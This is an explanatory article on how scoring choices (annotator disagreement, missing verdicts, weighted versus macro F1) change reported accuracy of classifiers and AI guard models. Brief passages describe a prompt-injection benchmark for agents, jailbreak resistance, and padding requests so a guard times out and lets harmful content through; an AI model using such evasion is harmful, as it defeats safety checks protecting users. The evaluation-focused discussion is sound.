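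An intermediate version, with eight models, shows in more detail where the problem occurs. The tasks included rating summaries for fluency and checking whether one text agrees with the facts in another. On fluency, the models' own values of β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53, so they handled doubtful cases very differently. One forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo as the best judge of fluency, but that model's estimate of the share of fluent summaries was 28 percentage points further off than the estimate from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model for the purpose. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, a standard agreement measure did identify the best judge. The human response sets were again simulated, with β varied over the range found in the models.

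An evaluator who already has a dataset of forced choices does not have to start again. In the simulations, 100 texts with both kinds of rating were enough to estimate how raters choose between labels they find reasonable, and judges selected with this estimate performed almost as well as those selected with full information. If an evaluator cannot collect even 100 such ratings, the team recommends comparing the full distributions of human and model ratings instead of the majority votes. The team recommends different statistics for this comparison in different versions of the paper.

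### Three ways to treat a disputed text

Response sets support one kind of leniency, which is to accept a label if enough raters found it reasonable. Evaluators can also accept any label that at least one annotator gave, or delete disputed texts from the test set. These three methods raise scores by different amounts and for different reasons, though all of them can look like sensible allowances for disagreement.

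Suppose five annotators label 100 posts as harmful or benign. They are unanimous on 60 posts and split on 40. A classifier matches the majority on 57 of the unanimous posts and 24 of the disputed ones. Each annotator also gives a response set, which lists every label they find reasonable for a post. On 15 of the disputed posts, most annotators find both labels reasonable. On the other 25, most find only the majority label reasonable. The classifier gives the minority label on 8 of the 15. The last column shows the expected score from labeling each post by coin flip.

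| Scoring convention | Calculation | Classifier | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the majority vote | (57 + 24) / 100 | 81% | 50% |
| Accept labels that most annotators find reasonable | (57 + 24 + 8) / 100 | 89% | 57.5% |
| Accept any label that any annotator gave | (57 + 40) / 100 | 97% | 70% |
| Delete disputed posts | 57 / 60 | 95% | 50% |

The classifier's verdicts are the same in every row. Accepting reasonable labels adds eight points, all of which come from posts where most annotators endorsed the classifier's answer. The coin's score also rises, because some posts now have two acceptable answers.

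If any annotator's label is accepted, a classifier is marked correct on all 40 disputed posts whatever it answers, because there are only two labels and each was chosen by at least one annotator. On tasks with many labels the effect is smaller, but accepting every annotator's label still raises the score that guessing earns. The score also depends on the number of annotators. If each annotator has an independent 5% chance of giving a mistaken label, at least one mistaken label will appear on 14% of posts with three annotators and on 40% with ten. The same classifier would score higher on the test set with ten annotators, because more mistaken labels would be accepted as correct.

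Deleting the posts that annotators disagree on raises a classifier's score because the classifier makes more mistakes on those posts. Unlike accepting more than one label, deletion doesn't raise the score of random guessing. A coin flip still scores 50%, so comparing the classifier with guessing would not reveal the inflation. If the evaluator keeps only unanimous posts, each extra annotator adds another chance of disagreement, and the test set shrinks towards the most obvious cases.

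Whether deleting disputed posts is misleading depends on what the evaluator claims. A score of 95% on posts with an undisputed label is a fair measure of how well the classifier handles clear cases, but it does not estimate accuracy on a platform where 40% of posts are open to dispute, since the classifier will have to label those too. An evaluator could report 95% on the unanimous posts and 60% agreement with the majority on the others, which would keep the information that deletion loses. Another option is to have experts settle the disputes, as Yang and colleagues partly did.

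A platform might reasonably exclude disputed posts from its accuracy score if it could recognise them before seeing any human labels and pass them to moderators. *Will Annotators Disagree?*, by Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, addresses a version of this problem by comparing two ways to find arguments whose underlying values are a matter of opinion. One predicts the values and infers disagreement from those predictions, while the other predicts disagreement directly. A system built on such a method would still sometimes misjudge whether a post was disputed, and its score should include those mistakes.

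### When a single label is still the right standard

A company that enforces a written content policy may object that its annotators' opinions don't matter. If the policy bans any call for violence against a named person, an annotator who considers "harmless" a reasonable label for one has misread the policy, and the classifier deserves no credit for the same mistake. Guerdan and colleagues partly agree. They first recommend writing instructions that tell raters how to settle doubtful cases, or adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. Qwen3Guard's label "controversial" resembles such an option, and an evaluator could score it directly if the annotators had the same three choices. But clearer instructions cannot remove all doubt about a property such as helpfulness, and even if a policy bans "threats", people must still decide whether the comment about the referee is a threat.

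Another worry is that raters will endorse every label to save effort. In the software notes, Guerdan replies that a forced choice only hides uncertainty, whereas response sets let the evaluator decide openly how much support a label needs. That addresses the objection that response sets make evaluation less informative, but it does not stop lazy raters from endorsing everything, so Guerdan still recommends attention checks. Guerdan also argues that response sets may take less effort on yes-or-no questions, because raters no longer have to agonise over ties, and more effort when there are many labels, though the team has not measured this.

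A more technical weakness is that the correction based on 100 texts assumes all raters choose between reasonable labels in the same way, which the team acknowledges may not be true. Suppose younger raters who find both labels reasonable usually choose "not toxic" and older ones usually choose "toxic". A correction estimated mostly from younger raters would then give the wrong answer for a dataset that older people had labelled.

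In safety work, response sets can also make scoring stricter. Sometimes a minority of raters recognise a slur or a coded threat that the others miss, and a majority vote then records the text as harmless. An evaluator who worries more about missed harm than about false alarms can count a text as harmful once a quarter of raters find that label reasonable. Under this rule, both comments in the earlier table would count as toxic, and a classifier that labelled them non-toxic would be wrong on both, even though it matched the majority vote. The evaluator has to fix the cut-off before seeing the classifier's results, so that it can't be chosen to improve the score.

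## What happens when cases without a verdict are left out?

Evaluators drop some cases because people cannot agree on the label, and others because the classifier gave no usable answer. Dropping the second kind means the reported score covers only the cases the classifier answered. Missing verdicts are seldom random, so the remaining cases can be easier, or less often harmful, than the full test set.

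### Why verdicts go missing

Some classifiers abstain on purpose. The one in *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (Williams, Sobey and Karafili, 2026) names the hacking group behind a malicious program only if the evidence is strong enough, and otherwise leaves the program to a human analyst. A language model used as a classifier may also refuse to give a label, because developers train chat models to turn down harmful requests. For example, it may decline to discuss a text about explosives when its task was only to label the text "unsafe".

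Many verdicts are missing because of technical failures. The evaluator's software looks for a particular word or format, but the model writes something else or stops before it reaches a conclusion. Long inputs can also exceed the system's time or length limits.

Abstention is designed for hard cases, and refusals occur mostly on harmful ones. Time-outs are most likely on long records of AI agents, which also contain more steps at which something can go wrong. The rate of unreadable output depends heavily on the model, and even a strong model can have a high rate. When Wang and colleagues extended their rerun of R-Judge to more models, only 20.1% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 contained a valid verdict. They required at least 90%, so they left GPT-5 out of the analysis.

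### A hundred missing verdicts

In the thousand-conversation example, the guard model gave no verdict on 40 of the 100 harmful conversations and 60 of the 900 benign ones. The table shows five ways to treat the cases without a verdict.

| Treatment of missing verdicts | Recall | Precision | F1 | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 5.0% | 94.3% |
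| Count them as cleared | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 4.7% | 90.9% |
| Count them as flagged | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 11.3% | 88.9% |
| Count them all as wrong | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 11.3% | 84.9% |
| Count them all as right | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 4.7% | 94.9% |

Leaving out the 100 conversations without a verdict makes the guard's reported F1 and accuracy higher than they would be in use, whether the chatbot let those conversations through or blocked them.

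Counting missing verdicts as cleared is right for a chatbot that answers unless the guard flags the request, or for a monitor that alerts staff only to flagged conversations. An operator might let requests through without a verdict to avoid annoying users when the guard is slow. But then anyone who learns how to make the guard time out, perhaps by padding a request with thousands of irrelevant words, can get a harmful request past it.

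Counting cases without a verdict as flagged suits a gate that blocks everything the guard has not approved, such as a check before an agent transfers money. This gate would block 102 benign conversations, compared with 42 if it blocked only those the guard had flagged.

The guard gave no verdict on 40% of harmful conversations and about 7% of benign ones. A missing verdict is therefore about six times as likely on a harmful conversation, which makes it a useful warning sign that evaluators lose when they drop these cases.

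### Coverage, selective accuracy and bounds

Two figures describe a classifier that does not always answer:

coverage = cases with a usable verdict / all cases

selective accuracy = correct verdicts / cases with a usable verdict

The guard has a coverage of 90% and a selective accuracy of 94.3%. But its coverage is only 60% for harmful conversations, compared with 93% for benign ones.

With both figures, a reader can work out the lowest and highest accuracy that the classifier could have on the full test set, whatever the reason for the gaps:

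lowest accuracy = coverage × selective accuracy

highest accuracy = coverage × selective accuracy + (1 − coverage)

The lower bound on accuracy counts every missing verdict as wrong, and the upper bound counts every one as right. For the guard, the bounds are 84.9% and 94.9%. The gap between them always equals the share of missing verdicts. For recall, only the missing verdicts on harmful cases matter, so the range is much wider, from 0.51 to 0.91. Dropping the cases without a verdict amounts to assuming that the guard would have judged them as accurately as the rest, which puts its accuracy close to the upper bound.

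A classifier that reports its confidence can trade coverage, the share of cases it answers, for accuracy. The evaluator ranks the cases by confidence and records the error rate among the most confident share. Repeating this for every share gives the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate against coverage. Suppose guard A answers every case and is wrong on 8%, while guard B answers 70% of cases and is wrong on 3% of those. If A is wrong on only 2% of the 70% of cases it is most confident about, A is better than B at the same coverage. The right coverage for a classifier depends on how serious the consequences of errors and abstentions are.

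Williams and colleagues provide a real example of this trade-off. Their ordinary classifier had to name one of 12 hacking groups for every program and was right about 90% of the time. The version that could abstain made 52% fewer errors and gave 3% fewer correct answers. These rounded figures give a coverage of about 92% and a selective accuracy of about 95%. Selective accuracy was therefore five points higher than the ordinary classifier's accuracy, even though the new version identified slightly fewer programs correctly. The change is probably still worthwhile for an analyst who would otherwise act on false leads.

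Selective accuracy also depends on which cases the evaluator counts. In the team's hardest test, 87% of the programs came from 60 groups that the classifier had never seen, so it should have abstained on them, and it did 94% of the time. The team reports a selective accuracy of 95% in this test, but counts only programs from the groups used in training. The unfamiliar programs that the classifier wrongly attributed made up about 5% of the test set, and programs from known groups made up only 13%, so at least a quarter of all its attributions were wrong.

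### Unusable output in a test of agents

InjecAgent, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reran, tests whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in what their tools return, such as an email. It scores agents rather than classifiers, but missing verdicts affect the score in the same way. The team gave 22 models the same 300 test cases, and the share of usable outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models.

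Wang and colleagues scored each model as the share of usable outputs in which it resisted the attack. They then calculated a lower bound by counting every unusable output as a successful attack, and an upper bound by counting every unusable output as a safe response. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Usable outputs | Score if unusable outputs are dropped | Counted as attacks | Counted as safe |
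|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.7% | 31.9% | 12.3% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.0% | 71.0% | 70.3% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 82.7% | 94.0% | 77.7% | 95.0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, looks far less safe than Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash if the evaluator drops unusable outputs, but slightly safer if the evaluator counts them as safe. Among all 22 models, GPT-4.1 nano ranks second for safety and o3-mini eighth if the evaluator drops unusable outputs. If the evaluator counts them as successful attacks, o3-mini rises to third and GPT-4.1 nano falls to eighth.

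Counting unusable output as safe rewards incompetence, even though an agent that produces a garbled command does not leak anyone's data on that occasion. A program that tolerates more errors when reading the output might turn the same command into a working attack. More capable models tended to produce more usable output (a rank correlation of 0.55), so the rule would mostly help weaker models.

Wang and colleagues used the InjecAgent scores to study how the benchmark relates to other tests. Despite the wide bounds, changing how unusable output was treated altered the size of those correlations but none of the qualitative conclusions. Evaluators can report bounds even when some are wide, and check whether the conclusion they care about holds throughout the range.

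The same check works when whole models are missing. Two models had no valid score on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. Among the others, after an adjustment for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The team tried over 10,000 pairs of possible scores for the two missing models, and the correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78. But at the low end, the uncertainty interval included zero.

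### Benchmarks that penalise missing verdicts

Some benchmark designers no longer drop failed outputs. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on auditing hospital records, for example deciding whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The agent must answer yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous. A missing or unreadable verdict counts as wrong. The last two verdicts defer the case to a human, and an agent that chooses one of them gets credit only if the reference label is that same verdict.

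The reference labels include cases that nobody could settle from the record, so the team can measure two opposite faults. The over-commitment rate is the share of unsettled cases on which an agent answers yes or no, and the over-abstention rate is the share of settled cases on which it defers. All 16 systems tested had a higher over-commitment rate than over-abstention rate. Accuracy on answered cases alone would not have shown either fault clearly.

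Chatrath and colleagues apply the strict rule to accuracy but not to all their measures. They score the soundness of an agent's procedure only on runs that ended in a readable report, and they score its consistency only on cases where every attempt produced a gradable verdict. An agent that tended to crash on difficult records would lose accuracy, but its average scores for soundness and consistency might rise.

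Counting malformed outputs as abstentions can also inflate a model's score. Shoaib, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIC*, tested three small language models on requests to trace the effects of a change in an aircraft's wiring. In 24 of the 168 cases, the request was too vague or contradictory to act on, and the right response was to abstain. Each model returned four malformed outputs on these 24 cases, which the team recorded separately and gave no credit. Two of the models never abstained correctly, so they scored zero. Counting the malformed outputs as abstentions would have raised their scores to 17% and the third model's from 42% to 58%.

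The team also measured what deliberate caution costs. A rule made the models abstain whenever the wording of a request gave no distinctive support for any change they had selected. This raised correct abstentions to 16 of 24 for every model. On the requests that did have an answer, coverage fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, but the share of fully correct answers fell by only 4 to 6 points. Most of the answers that the rule suppressed were therefore at least partly wrong. (The team devised the rule after seeing the main results, so it may work less well on new requests.)

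For recall, the stricter convention is simple. Williams and colleagues define it as

effective recall = TP / (TP + FN + abstentions)

where only abstentions on cases that belong to the class should count. For the guard model, this is 0.51. Williams and colleagues do not report effective recall separately, because they treat abstention as an additional class and their software then counts abstentions as misses anyway. Another evaluator's software might delete those cases first and report 0.85. Both evaluators would call the result "recall".

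### Unreadable heart scans

Medical researchers have measured how much this choice matters for coronary CT angiography, a scan that shows whether the heart's arteries have narrowed. They test its accuracy against conventional angiography, which is established but more invasive. Some scans are unreadable, and the usual confusion matrix, which doctors call a 2×2 table, has no row for them. A 3×2 table adds one, as the table of the thousand conversations did.

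Schütz (2013) compared the two kinds of table in *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, a dissertation based on a 2012 *BMJ* article that Schütz wrote with Peter Schlattmann and Marc Dewey. The team could calculate both tables for 26 of the 120 eligible studies. For the 3×2 table, they used the intention-to-diagnose rule, which counts an unreadable scan as a miss if the patient is ill and as a false alarm if the patient is healthy.

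Pooled sensitivity, the medical term for recall, fell from 98.2% to 92.7%. The share of ill patients the scan failed to detect roughly quadrupled, from 1.8% to 7.3%. The positive likelihood ratio, the factor by which a positive scan raises the odds that the patient is ill, fell from 9.1 to 4.4.

Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, objected that intention to diagnose is too harsh. Their estimates for the same 26 studies show how each way of handling cases without a verdict changes the two rates.

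| Treatment of unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Count them as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Count them as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Count them all as wrong | 91.7% | 76.2% |

The argument for dropping unreadable scans assumes that, among ill patients, a scan is equally likely to be unreadable whether the test would have been right or wrong, and that the same is true among healthy patients. If so, the readable scans are a fair sample of each group, and dropping the others leaves sensitivity and specificity unbiased. In simulations with a true sensitivity of 70%, a true specificity of 90% and one result in ten missing, intention to diagnose underestimated both rates by about 12% of their true value, while dropping the missing results caused almost no bias.

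The simulations cannot show whether the assumption holds, because Ma and colleagues generated all the missing results in line with it. The assumption is doubtful for heart scans. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021) explains that unreadable results are especially common where calcium has built up in an artery. These deposits are part of the disease, and they also make a narrowing harder to judge. For safety classifiers, the bias could go in either direction. A model that refuses to process the most graphic threats would probably have flagged them, so dropping them would make its recall look too low. A model that gives no verdict on long, subtle conversations because it cannot follow them would probably have missed much of the harm in them, so dropping them would make its recall look too high.

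Even if the assumption holds, dropping cases can still distort precision and F1 when more verdicts are missing in one class than in the other, and it does not always inflate them. For the thousand conversations, the assumption implies that the guard would have had the same recall of 0.85 and false positive rate of 5% on the full set, but an F1 of 0.74 instead of 0.67. Dropping the cases without verdicts removed 40% of the harmful conversations but few of the benign ones, which made the guard's flags look less precise.

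Ma and colleagues answer a partly different question from Schütz. They estimate how well the test would perform if it always gave a result, which is useful to an engineer who expects to fix the cases where it doesn't. Schütz measures how well the test works for patients as it is, and someone about to install a guard model needs the equivalent figure.

The best way to count cases without a verdict depends on what will happen to them in practice. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* (2025) studied patients being assessed for a new heart valve, and 78 of their 285 arteries were unreadable. Accuracy was 87% without the unreadable arteries and 66% with them. Including them also lowered the share of positive results that were correct from 56% to 27%, while the share for negative results stayed at 95%. This pattern suggests that the study counted unreadable arteries as diseased, which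 leaves the negative results unchanged. A clear scan could still rule out disease, but many patients would have unnecessary follow-up examinations. Similarly, if a guard blocks whatever it cannot judge, the content it allows is as reliably safe as before, but it blocks more harmless content.

Other studies have since used the worst-case rule, including a 2019 meta-analysis of individual patient data, *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*. However, an overview in the *BMJ* by Shinkins and coauthors found that studies of diagnostic accuracy do not even report inconclusive results consistently.

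### "Inconclusive" in the crime laboratory

Firearms examiners compare spent cartridge cases under a microscope to decide whether the same gun fired them. They may answer identification, elimination or inconclusive. How inconclusive answers are scored has legal consequences, because American judges consider a method's error rate when they decide whether to admit it as evidence.

In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, an FBI study known as Ames II, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) had 173 volunteer examiners make 8,640 comparisons and estimated false positive rates below 1%. But well over 40% of the answers were inconclusive, according to *A call for open science in forensics* (2024). Each examiner also decides when to answer "inconclusive", so a more cautious examiner can make fewer errors without being any better at telling guns apart.

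Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, calculated the rates both ways, using 1,811 comparisons by 228 examiners.

| | Inconclusive answers dropped | Inconclusive answers kept in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Same gun, correctly identified | 99.9% | 93.4% |
| Different guns, correctly eliminated | 99.1% | 63.5% |
| Same gun, wrongly eliminated | 0.1% | 0.1% |
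| Different guns, wrongly identified | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Specificity fell much further than sensitivity because examiners answered "inconclusive" on 35.9% of pairs from different guns, but on only 6.5% of pairs from the same gun. This harms innocent suspects whose guns did not fire the cartridge, because an elimination would have helped to clear them. An inconclusive answer should count somewhat in their favour, since it multiplied the odds that the guns were different by 5.6. For one of the two pistol models in the study, 145 of the 148 inconclusive answers were for pairs from different guns. Guyll and colleagues therefore want prosecutors to disclose such results to the defence.

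The last row of the table can mislead readers, because keeping inconclusive answers in the total lowers the error rates as well as the accuracy rates. These answers enlarge the denominator without counting as errors. The guard model's developer could use the same method to report, truthfully, that the model wrongly cleared only 9% of harmful conversations, even though it flagged only 51% of them. If a classifier often gives no answer, readers can learn little from a low error rate unless they also see the share of correct answers.

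Researchers on handwriting evidence have argued over this point. Kukucka wrote that Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues had in effect counted inconclusive answers as correct in one study. In *Reply to Kukucka* (2022), they answered that they had counted these answers neither as errors in the error rates nor as correct in the accuracy rates, and that they had published the rate Kukucka preferred, among many others. Their defence is sound as long as readers see all the rates, but not if a lawyer or a salesperson quotes the error rate alone.

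Dropping inconclusive answers can also hide differences in difficulty. The examiners in the study by Guyll and colleagues had more trouble with Beretta pistols, which leave fewer marks. Sensitivity was practically perfect for both pistol models when inconclusive answers were dropped, but it was 87.4% for the Beretta and 99.3% for the other model when they were included. Guyll and colleagues also give an extreme example in which one method identifies 100 of 100 matching pairs, while another identifies only one and calls the other 99 inconclusive. Both methods have a sensitivity of 100% if the evaluator ignores inconclusive answers.

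### When dropping cases is fair

The argument for dropping cases is that a good expert recognises when the evidence doesn't support a verdict. *Blind testing in firearms* (2022) compares an inconclusive finding to a toxicology test's detection limit, the level below which the laboratory cannot measure a substance. Examiners must be free to report that the evidence is insufficient, but if it allowed a definite answer, an inconclusive one should be checked for error. Penalising every inconclusive answer would push examiners, and classifiers, to guess. Guyll and colleagues add that dropping these answers can make comparisons of examiners' skill fairer when one study used much harder material than another.

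The argument for leaving out cases without a verdict is strongest when the system hands uncertain cases to people. If a moderator reads every conversation on which the guard gives no verdict, selective accuracy is a reasonable measure of the decisions the guard does make. Cases where the guard malfunctions can also be left out, provided that the system detects the malfunction and passes the case to a moderator.

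The operator still needs to know how well the guard and the moderators work together. If the moderators correctly judge 90% of the harmful conversations they receive and 90% of the benign ones, they catch 36 of the 40 harmful ones and wrongly flag 6 of the 60 benign ones. Together, the guard and the moderators then have a recall of 87% and a false positive rate of 5.3%, which is better than either automatic policy. To calculate these rates, the operator needs the guard's coverage and its correct and wrong verdicts for harmful and benign cases separately. The operator also needs to measure the moderators' accuracy on the cases they receive, which may be harder than average.

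The evaluator should also state how many cases moderators will have to read and what happens if they fall behind. At the guard's rate of missing verdicts, a service with a million conversations a day would send 100,000 of them to moderators. If the moderators fall behind and the service lets the unread conversations through, those conversations count as cleared, and recall on them is zero.

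## How can an average hide failure on rare harms and values?

Suppose the evaluator counts a conversation without a verdict as cleared. The guard in the thousand-conversation example then flags 51 of the 100 harmful conversations and 42 of the 900 benign ones. Its F1 is 0.53 when "harmful" is the positive class and 0.95 when "benign" is. Many reports give only one figure for all classes, and there are three common ways to compute it.

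- Macro F1 is the unweighted mean of the class F1 scores, so harmful and benign conversations count equally.
- Weighted F1 is also a mean, but each class counts in proportion to its prevalence. Benign conversations therefore carry 90% of the weight.
- Micro F1 applies the F1 formula to the totals for all classes together.

Micro F1 equals accuracy if every case has exactly one correct label and gets exactly one verdict. Each wrong verdict is a false positive for the class the guard chose and a false negative for the class it should have chosen, so the formula reduces to the share of correct verdicts. The table compares the guard with two worse guards.

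| Guard | Harmful-class F1 | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 | Accuracy (micro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original guard | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Misses 25 more harmful conversations | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Clears every conversation | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The second guard catches about half as much harm as the first, but its weighted F1 is only four points lower. The third catches no harm and still has a weighted F1 of 0.85.

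### Five values nobody would miss

Micro F1 differs from accuracy in multi-label tasks, but frequent labels still dominate any score that counts cases instead of classes, so such a score can hide failure on rare labels. *SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which 39 teams built programs to decide which of 20 value categories an argument draws on. In the main dataset, 47.6% of arguments express concern for equality and justice, but only about 3.4% express hedonism. The organisers chose a macro score to "weigh each category the same".

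The leaderboard for *Human Value Detection 2023*, part of the Touché series of competitions, lists each system's F1 on all 20 values, along with the scores of a program that answers "yes" to everything. That program's precision on a value equals the value's prevalence, so readers can work out each prevalence from the program's F1 scores and then calculate the weighted F1 that the organisers did not publish.

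| System | Values with an F1 of zero | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Smith (the winning team's code name) | 0 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| BERT baseline | 0 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Quintilian | 5 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

The team code-named Quintilian scored zero on stimulation, hedonism, face (keeping up one's public image), humility and interpersonal conformity (not upsetting others). Those five values make up a quarter of macro F1 but only about 7% of weighted F1, so the weighted score puts Quintilian level with the BERT baseline. BERT is an older language model that the organisers trained for comparison. Even the winner, with a macro F1 of 0.54, ranged from 0.84 on care for nature to 0.19 on humility.

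### Opitz's tests for a metric

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) sets out five properties that people seem to expect from a "macro" or "balanced" score, and proves which metrics have them.

| Metric | Never rises when an error is added | Treats classes differently from one another | Is a plain mean of class scores | Ignores the class mix | Has a known ceiling for guessing |
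|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (micro F1) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Macro recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Macro F1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weighted F1 | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Macro recall, the mean of the class recalls, is the only one of the four metrics with all five properties. With two classes, it is the same as balanced accuracy. Macro F1 lacks one property because precision, and therefore F1, changes with the class mix. Weighted F1 has only one of the properties, which is why Opitz places it next to accuracy on the spectrum from micro to macro metrics.

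The last column concerns chance correction. Suppose a program ignores the text and picks class i with probability z, and the prevalence of that class is p. On a large test set its precision for the class is p and its recall is z, so its F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 from guessing = 2pz / (p + z)

When a classifier guesses without looking at the input, its expected precision on a class is that class's share of the data, and its expected recall is the share of guesses it gives that class. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which never exceeds their ordinary mean, and over all classes these ordinary means add up to 1. Guessing therefore earns a macro F1 of at most 1/n with n classes, or 0.5 with two. Weighted F1 has no such ceiling. A guard that labels every conversation benign scores 0.85 if 90% of conversations are benign and 0.985 if 99% are, so a reader who sees a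 weighted F1 of 0.9 can't tell whether the guard has learned anything.

The 1/n ceiling for macro F1 applies only where each case has exactly one label. In the value competition, that ceiling would be 0.05, but the program that always answered "yes" had a macro F1 of 0.25.

The first column is odder because it means a classifier can raise its score by making a mistake. Suppose a test set has 10 posts about self-harm, 45 threats and 45 hateful posts. The classifier labels all the self-harm posts correctly, but calls every threat hateful and every hateful post a threat. Its weighted F1 is 0.100. Now add an eleventh self-harm post, which the classifier wrongly labels a threat. The F1 for self-harm drops from 1 to 0.952, but the class's weight rises from 10/100 to 11/101, so weighted F1 rises to 0.104. Accuracy falls, as it should, from 10% to 9.9%.

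Opitz's formula implies that an added error can raise weighted F1 only while the score is below 0.5, so this fault rarely matters for a good classifier. Cohen's kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient, two well-regarded metrics that correct for chance, can also rise after an error. The more serious problem is that weighted F1 does not cap the score that guessing can get, and this problem is worst where harm is rare.

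### The case for weighting

Evaluators who weight by prevalence usually argue that a score should reflect the cases a classifier will handle. If nine in ten conversations are benign, most of the mistakes users experience will be on benign conversations. A macro average would give a class of ten cases as much influence as a class of ten thousand, so a handful of rare cases could swing the result. Weighting by prevalence is reasonable for a tool that tags news articles by topic.

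The argument supports accuracy better than it supports weighted F1. Accuracy is easier to interpret, and Opitz found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1. The weights also come from the test set, whose mix of classes may be very different from that of real traffic. An evaluator who knows the expected mix of harmful and benign conversations can do better by calculating accuracy for that mix. The guard clears 95.3% of benign conversations and flags 51% of harmful ones, so if 1% of real conversations were harmful, it would be right about 94.9% of the time. If nobody knows the mix, Opitz advises leaning towards macro metrics.

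Frequency also doesn't measure importance. A platform may see a thousand insults for every credible threat of violence and still care more about the threat. It could weight each class by the harm a mistake would do, but weighting by prevalence gives insults a thousand times as much weight as threats.

### Two formulas with one name

An evaluator who settles on macro F1 still has a choice to make, because researchers use the name for two different calculations. The first is macro F1 as defined above. The second, the F1 of averages, takes the mean precision and the mean recall over all classes and then combines those two:

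F1 of averages = 2 × mean precision × mean recall / (mean precision + mean recall)

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that the second figure is never lower than the first. Write P and R for the precision and recall of a class, and let x and y run over all n classes. The difference between the two scores is

difference = [1 / (n × Σ(P + R))] × Σ (PₓRᵧ − PᵧRₓ)² / [(Pₓ + Rₓ)(Pᵧ + Rᵧ)]

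where the second sum covers every pair of classes. (Classes with zero precision and zero recall drop out of it.) Every term is a square divided by a positive number, so the difference cannot be negative. It is zero only if precision equals recall in every class. It is largest when some classes have near-perfect precision and almost no recall while others have the reverse, and it can then approach 0.5. With an odd number of classes the limit is slightly lower, about 0.44 for three.

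This is because macro F1 combines each class's precision with the same class's recall, whereas the F1 of averages uses precision already averaged across classes, so high precision on one class can offset low precision on another before recall is included. Opitz and Burst give an extreme example, shown here with class names added for illustration.

| | Truly harmful | Truly benign |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 10,000 |
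| Cleared | 0 | 100 |

This guard flags nearly everything. For the harmful class, its recall is 100/100 = 1 and its precision is 100/10,100 = 0.0099, so its F1 is 0.0196. For the benign class, its precision is 1, because all 100 cases it clears are benign, and its recall is 100/10,100 = 0.0099, so its F1 is again 0.0196. Macro F1 is therefore 0.0196, which fairly reflects a guard that is right in 200 of 10,200 cases. But mean precision and mean recall are both (0.0099 + 1) / 2 = 0.505, so the F1 of averages is 0.505. If the guard's 10,000 errors were instead 5,000 false alarms and 5,000 misses, both formulas would give 0.0196.

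Differences this large require a badly lopsided classifier. In simulations where Opitz and Burst spread the errors evenly over the wrong classes, the two scores differed by at most about two points. For the guard in the thousand-conversation example, both scores round to 0.739. But when Opitz and Burst simulated random guessing on a thousand datasets with a 95-to-5 class split, the kind that rare harms and values produce, the typical difference was 0.13, and the two formulas ranked the results quite differently (a rank correlation of 0.69).

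One technical advantage of the F1 of averages is that chance has an exact score, not just an upper bound, because every guessing strategy has an expected mean precision and mean recall of 1/n. Some applications also want lopsided errors, such as high recall on threats and high precision on insults. The F1 of averages would reward a classifier with that pattern, but it would equally reward one with the two classes swapped. Opitz and Burst recommend macro F1, or at least stating which formula was used. Opitz later checked 42 papers describing shared tasks and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula.

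### How the formula decided a contest with BERT

SemEval-2023 Task 4 used the F1 of averages. Kiesel and colleagues say so in a footnote, but the term in the main text is macro F1 and the term on the leaderboard is "averaged F1-score", which most readers would take to mean the mean of the 20 value scores.

Fang, Fang and Nguyen (2023), in *Epicurus at SemEval-2023 Task 4*, gave BERT definitions of each value, taken either from the annotators' instructions or from psychological surveys. BERT predicted whether an argument implied each definition, and the program averaged the predictions for each value and applied a cut-off. For each kind of definition, the team trained one version that gave extra weight to rare labels and one that did not. They chose the cut-offs to maximise macro F1 and learned only afterwards that the organisers used the other formula.

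On the main test set, the choice of calculation hardly mattered, because all four versions beat the BERT baseline either way. The second test set was harder, with 279 arguments from the *Nahj al-Balagha*, an Islamic religious text unlike anything in the training data.

| Model | Macro F1 | Official score (F1 of averages) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT baseline | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Survey definitions | 0.25 | 0.28 |
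| Annotators' definitions | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Survey definitions, extra weight on rare labels | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Annotators' definitions, extra weight on rare labels | 0.22 | 0.24 |

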